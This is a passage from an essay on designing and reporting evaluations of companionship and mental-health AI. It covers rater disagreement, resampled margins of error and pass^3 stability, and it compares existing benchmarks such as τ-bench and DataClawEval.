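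Five raters are warranted because experts disagree a great deal about such material. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated replies from language models, and only about 27% of the variance in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the replies. If the disagreement were random, averaging five experts' ratings would raise that share to 65%, and averaging eleven would raise it to 80%. But the disagreement was partly systematic, because the experts worked from different clinical principles, and it was greatest where the stakes were highest. The testers should therefore publish the spread of ratings as well as the average.

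The results should include the average at each difficulty level, the mean of the worst 10%, pass^3, worst-at-3, the intraclass correlation and the test for a break, each with a margin of error. They should also include a separate count of dangerous replies. To calculate the margins, the testers draw whole cases at random, with replacement, and recalculate each result thousands of times. Drawing single runs instead would make the margins too narrow. Qi and colleagues resampled the NICE questions this way and found that GPT-5.5's score of 78.6% could plausibly lie between 72.0% and 84.9%.

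A team limited to 300 conversations should probably run each of 150 cases twice. It would lose the checks on characters and simulated users, but it could still separate variation between runs from variation between cases.

### What existing benchmarks already do

No benchmark discussed here meets the whole plan, but most parts of the plan appear in at least one of them. The Echo-N1 test and EMPA have live users and difficulty labels that don't depend on the tested models' scores, but no repeated runs. CompanionBench has enough simulated users and judges, and it scores each ability separately. SOTOPIA varies the partner model, while AgentSense varies the characters and uses a majority vote of three judge models. HeartBench has human experts check the judge, though its hard set depends partly on earlier failures. NICE has blind review of its questions, three runs and margins of error, but no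 live conversation.

τ-bench comes closest on repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers it well suited to testing reliability because its long dialogues show how errors build up. An extension called τ-trait adds simulated users with distinct personalities and two new fields, telecoms and telehealth, as *CAST* (2026) describes. It has 218 tasks, but only 18 and 20 of them are in the new fields, so it can reveal only large failures to generalise. And helping somebody change a flight is a much easier thing to score than helping them grieve.

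The best example of how to report stability comes from outside conversation research. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 data-engineering tasks and ran four of them three times. For those four, it reports the best, average and worst of the three scores, as well as how many tasks each model solved at least once (pass@3) and all three times (pass^3). Tencent's Hy3 had a pass@3 of 75.5% but a pass^3 of only 49.0%, and its average score was 70.5 on its best runs and 43.7 on its worst. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best and worst runs differed by only 12.6 points.

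The paper also shows which tasks produced the low scores. Of 1,600 runs in the main comparison, 292 scored below 50. About a dozen tasks accounted for roughly half of these, and 37 tasks had none. A companionship benchmark could publish the same count for each family of users, which would show whether different models score low with the same families. The main ranking is a weaker example to follow, because it rests on one run per task and the top three models are only 1.1 points apart.

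Meng and colleagues' treatment of timeouts would be particularly useful for tests like Echo-N1's. They scored a run 0 if it reached the time limit without a result. GLM 5.2 timed out in 22% of its runs and came eleventh, with an average of 68.8, but it averaged 82.1 on the runs it finished, the highest of any model. They published both figures. The higher one probably overstates GLM 5.2's ability, since a model is more likely to run out of time on tasks that are hard for it. But without that figure, readers would have concluded that GLM 5.2 was mediocre at engineering, when it actually does well but often fails to finish.
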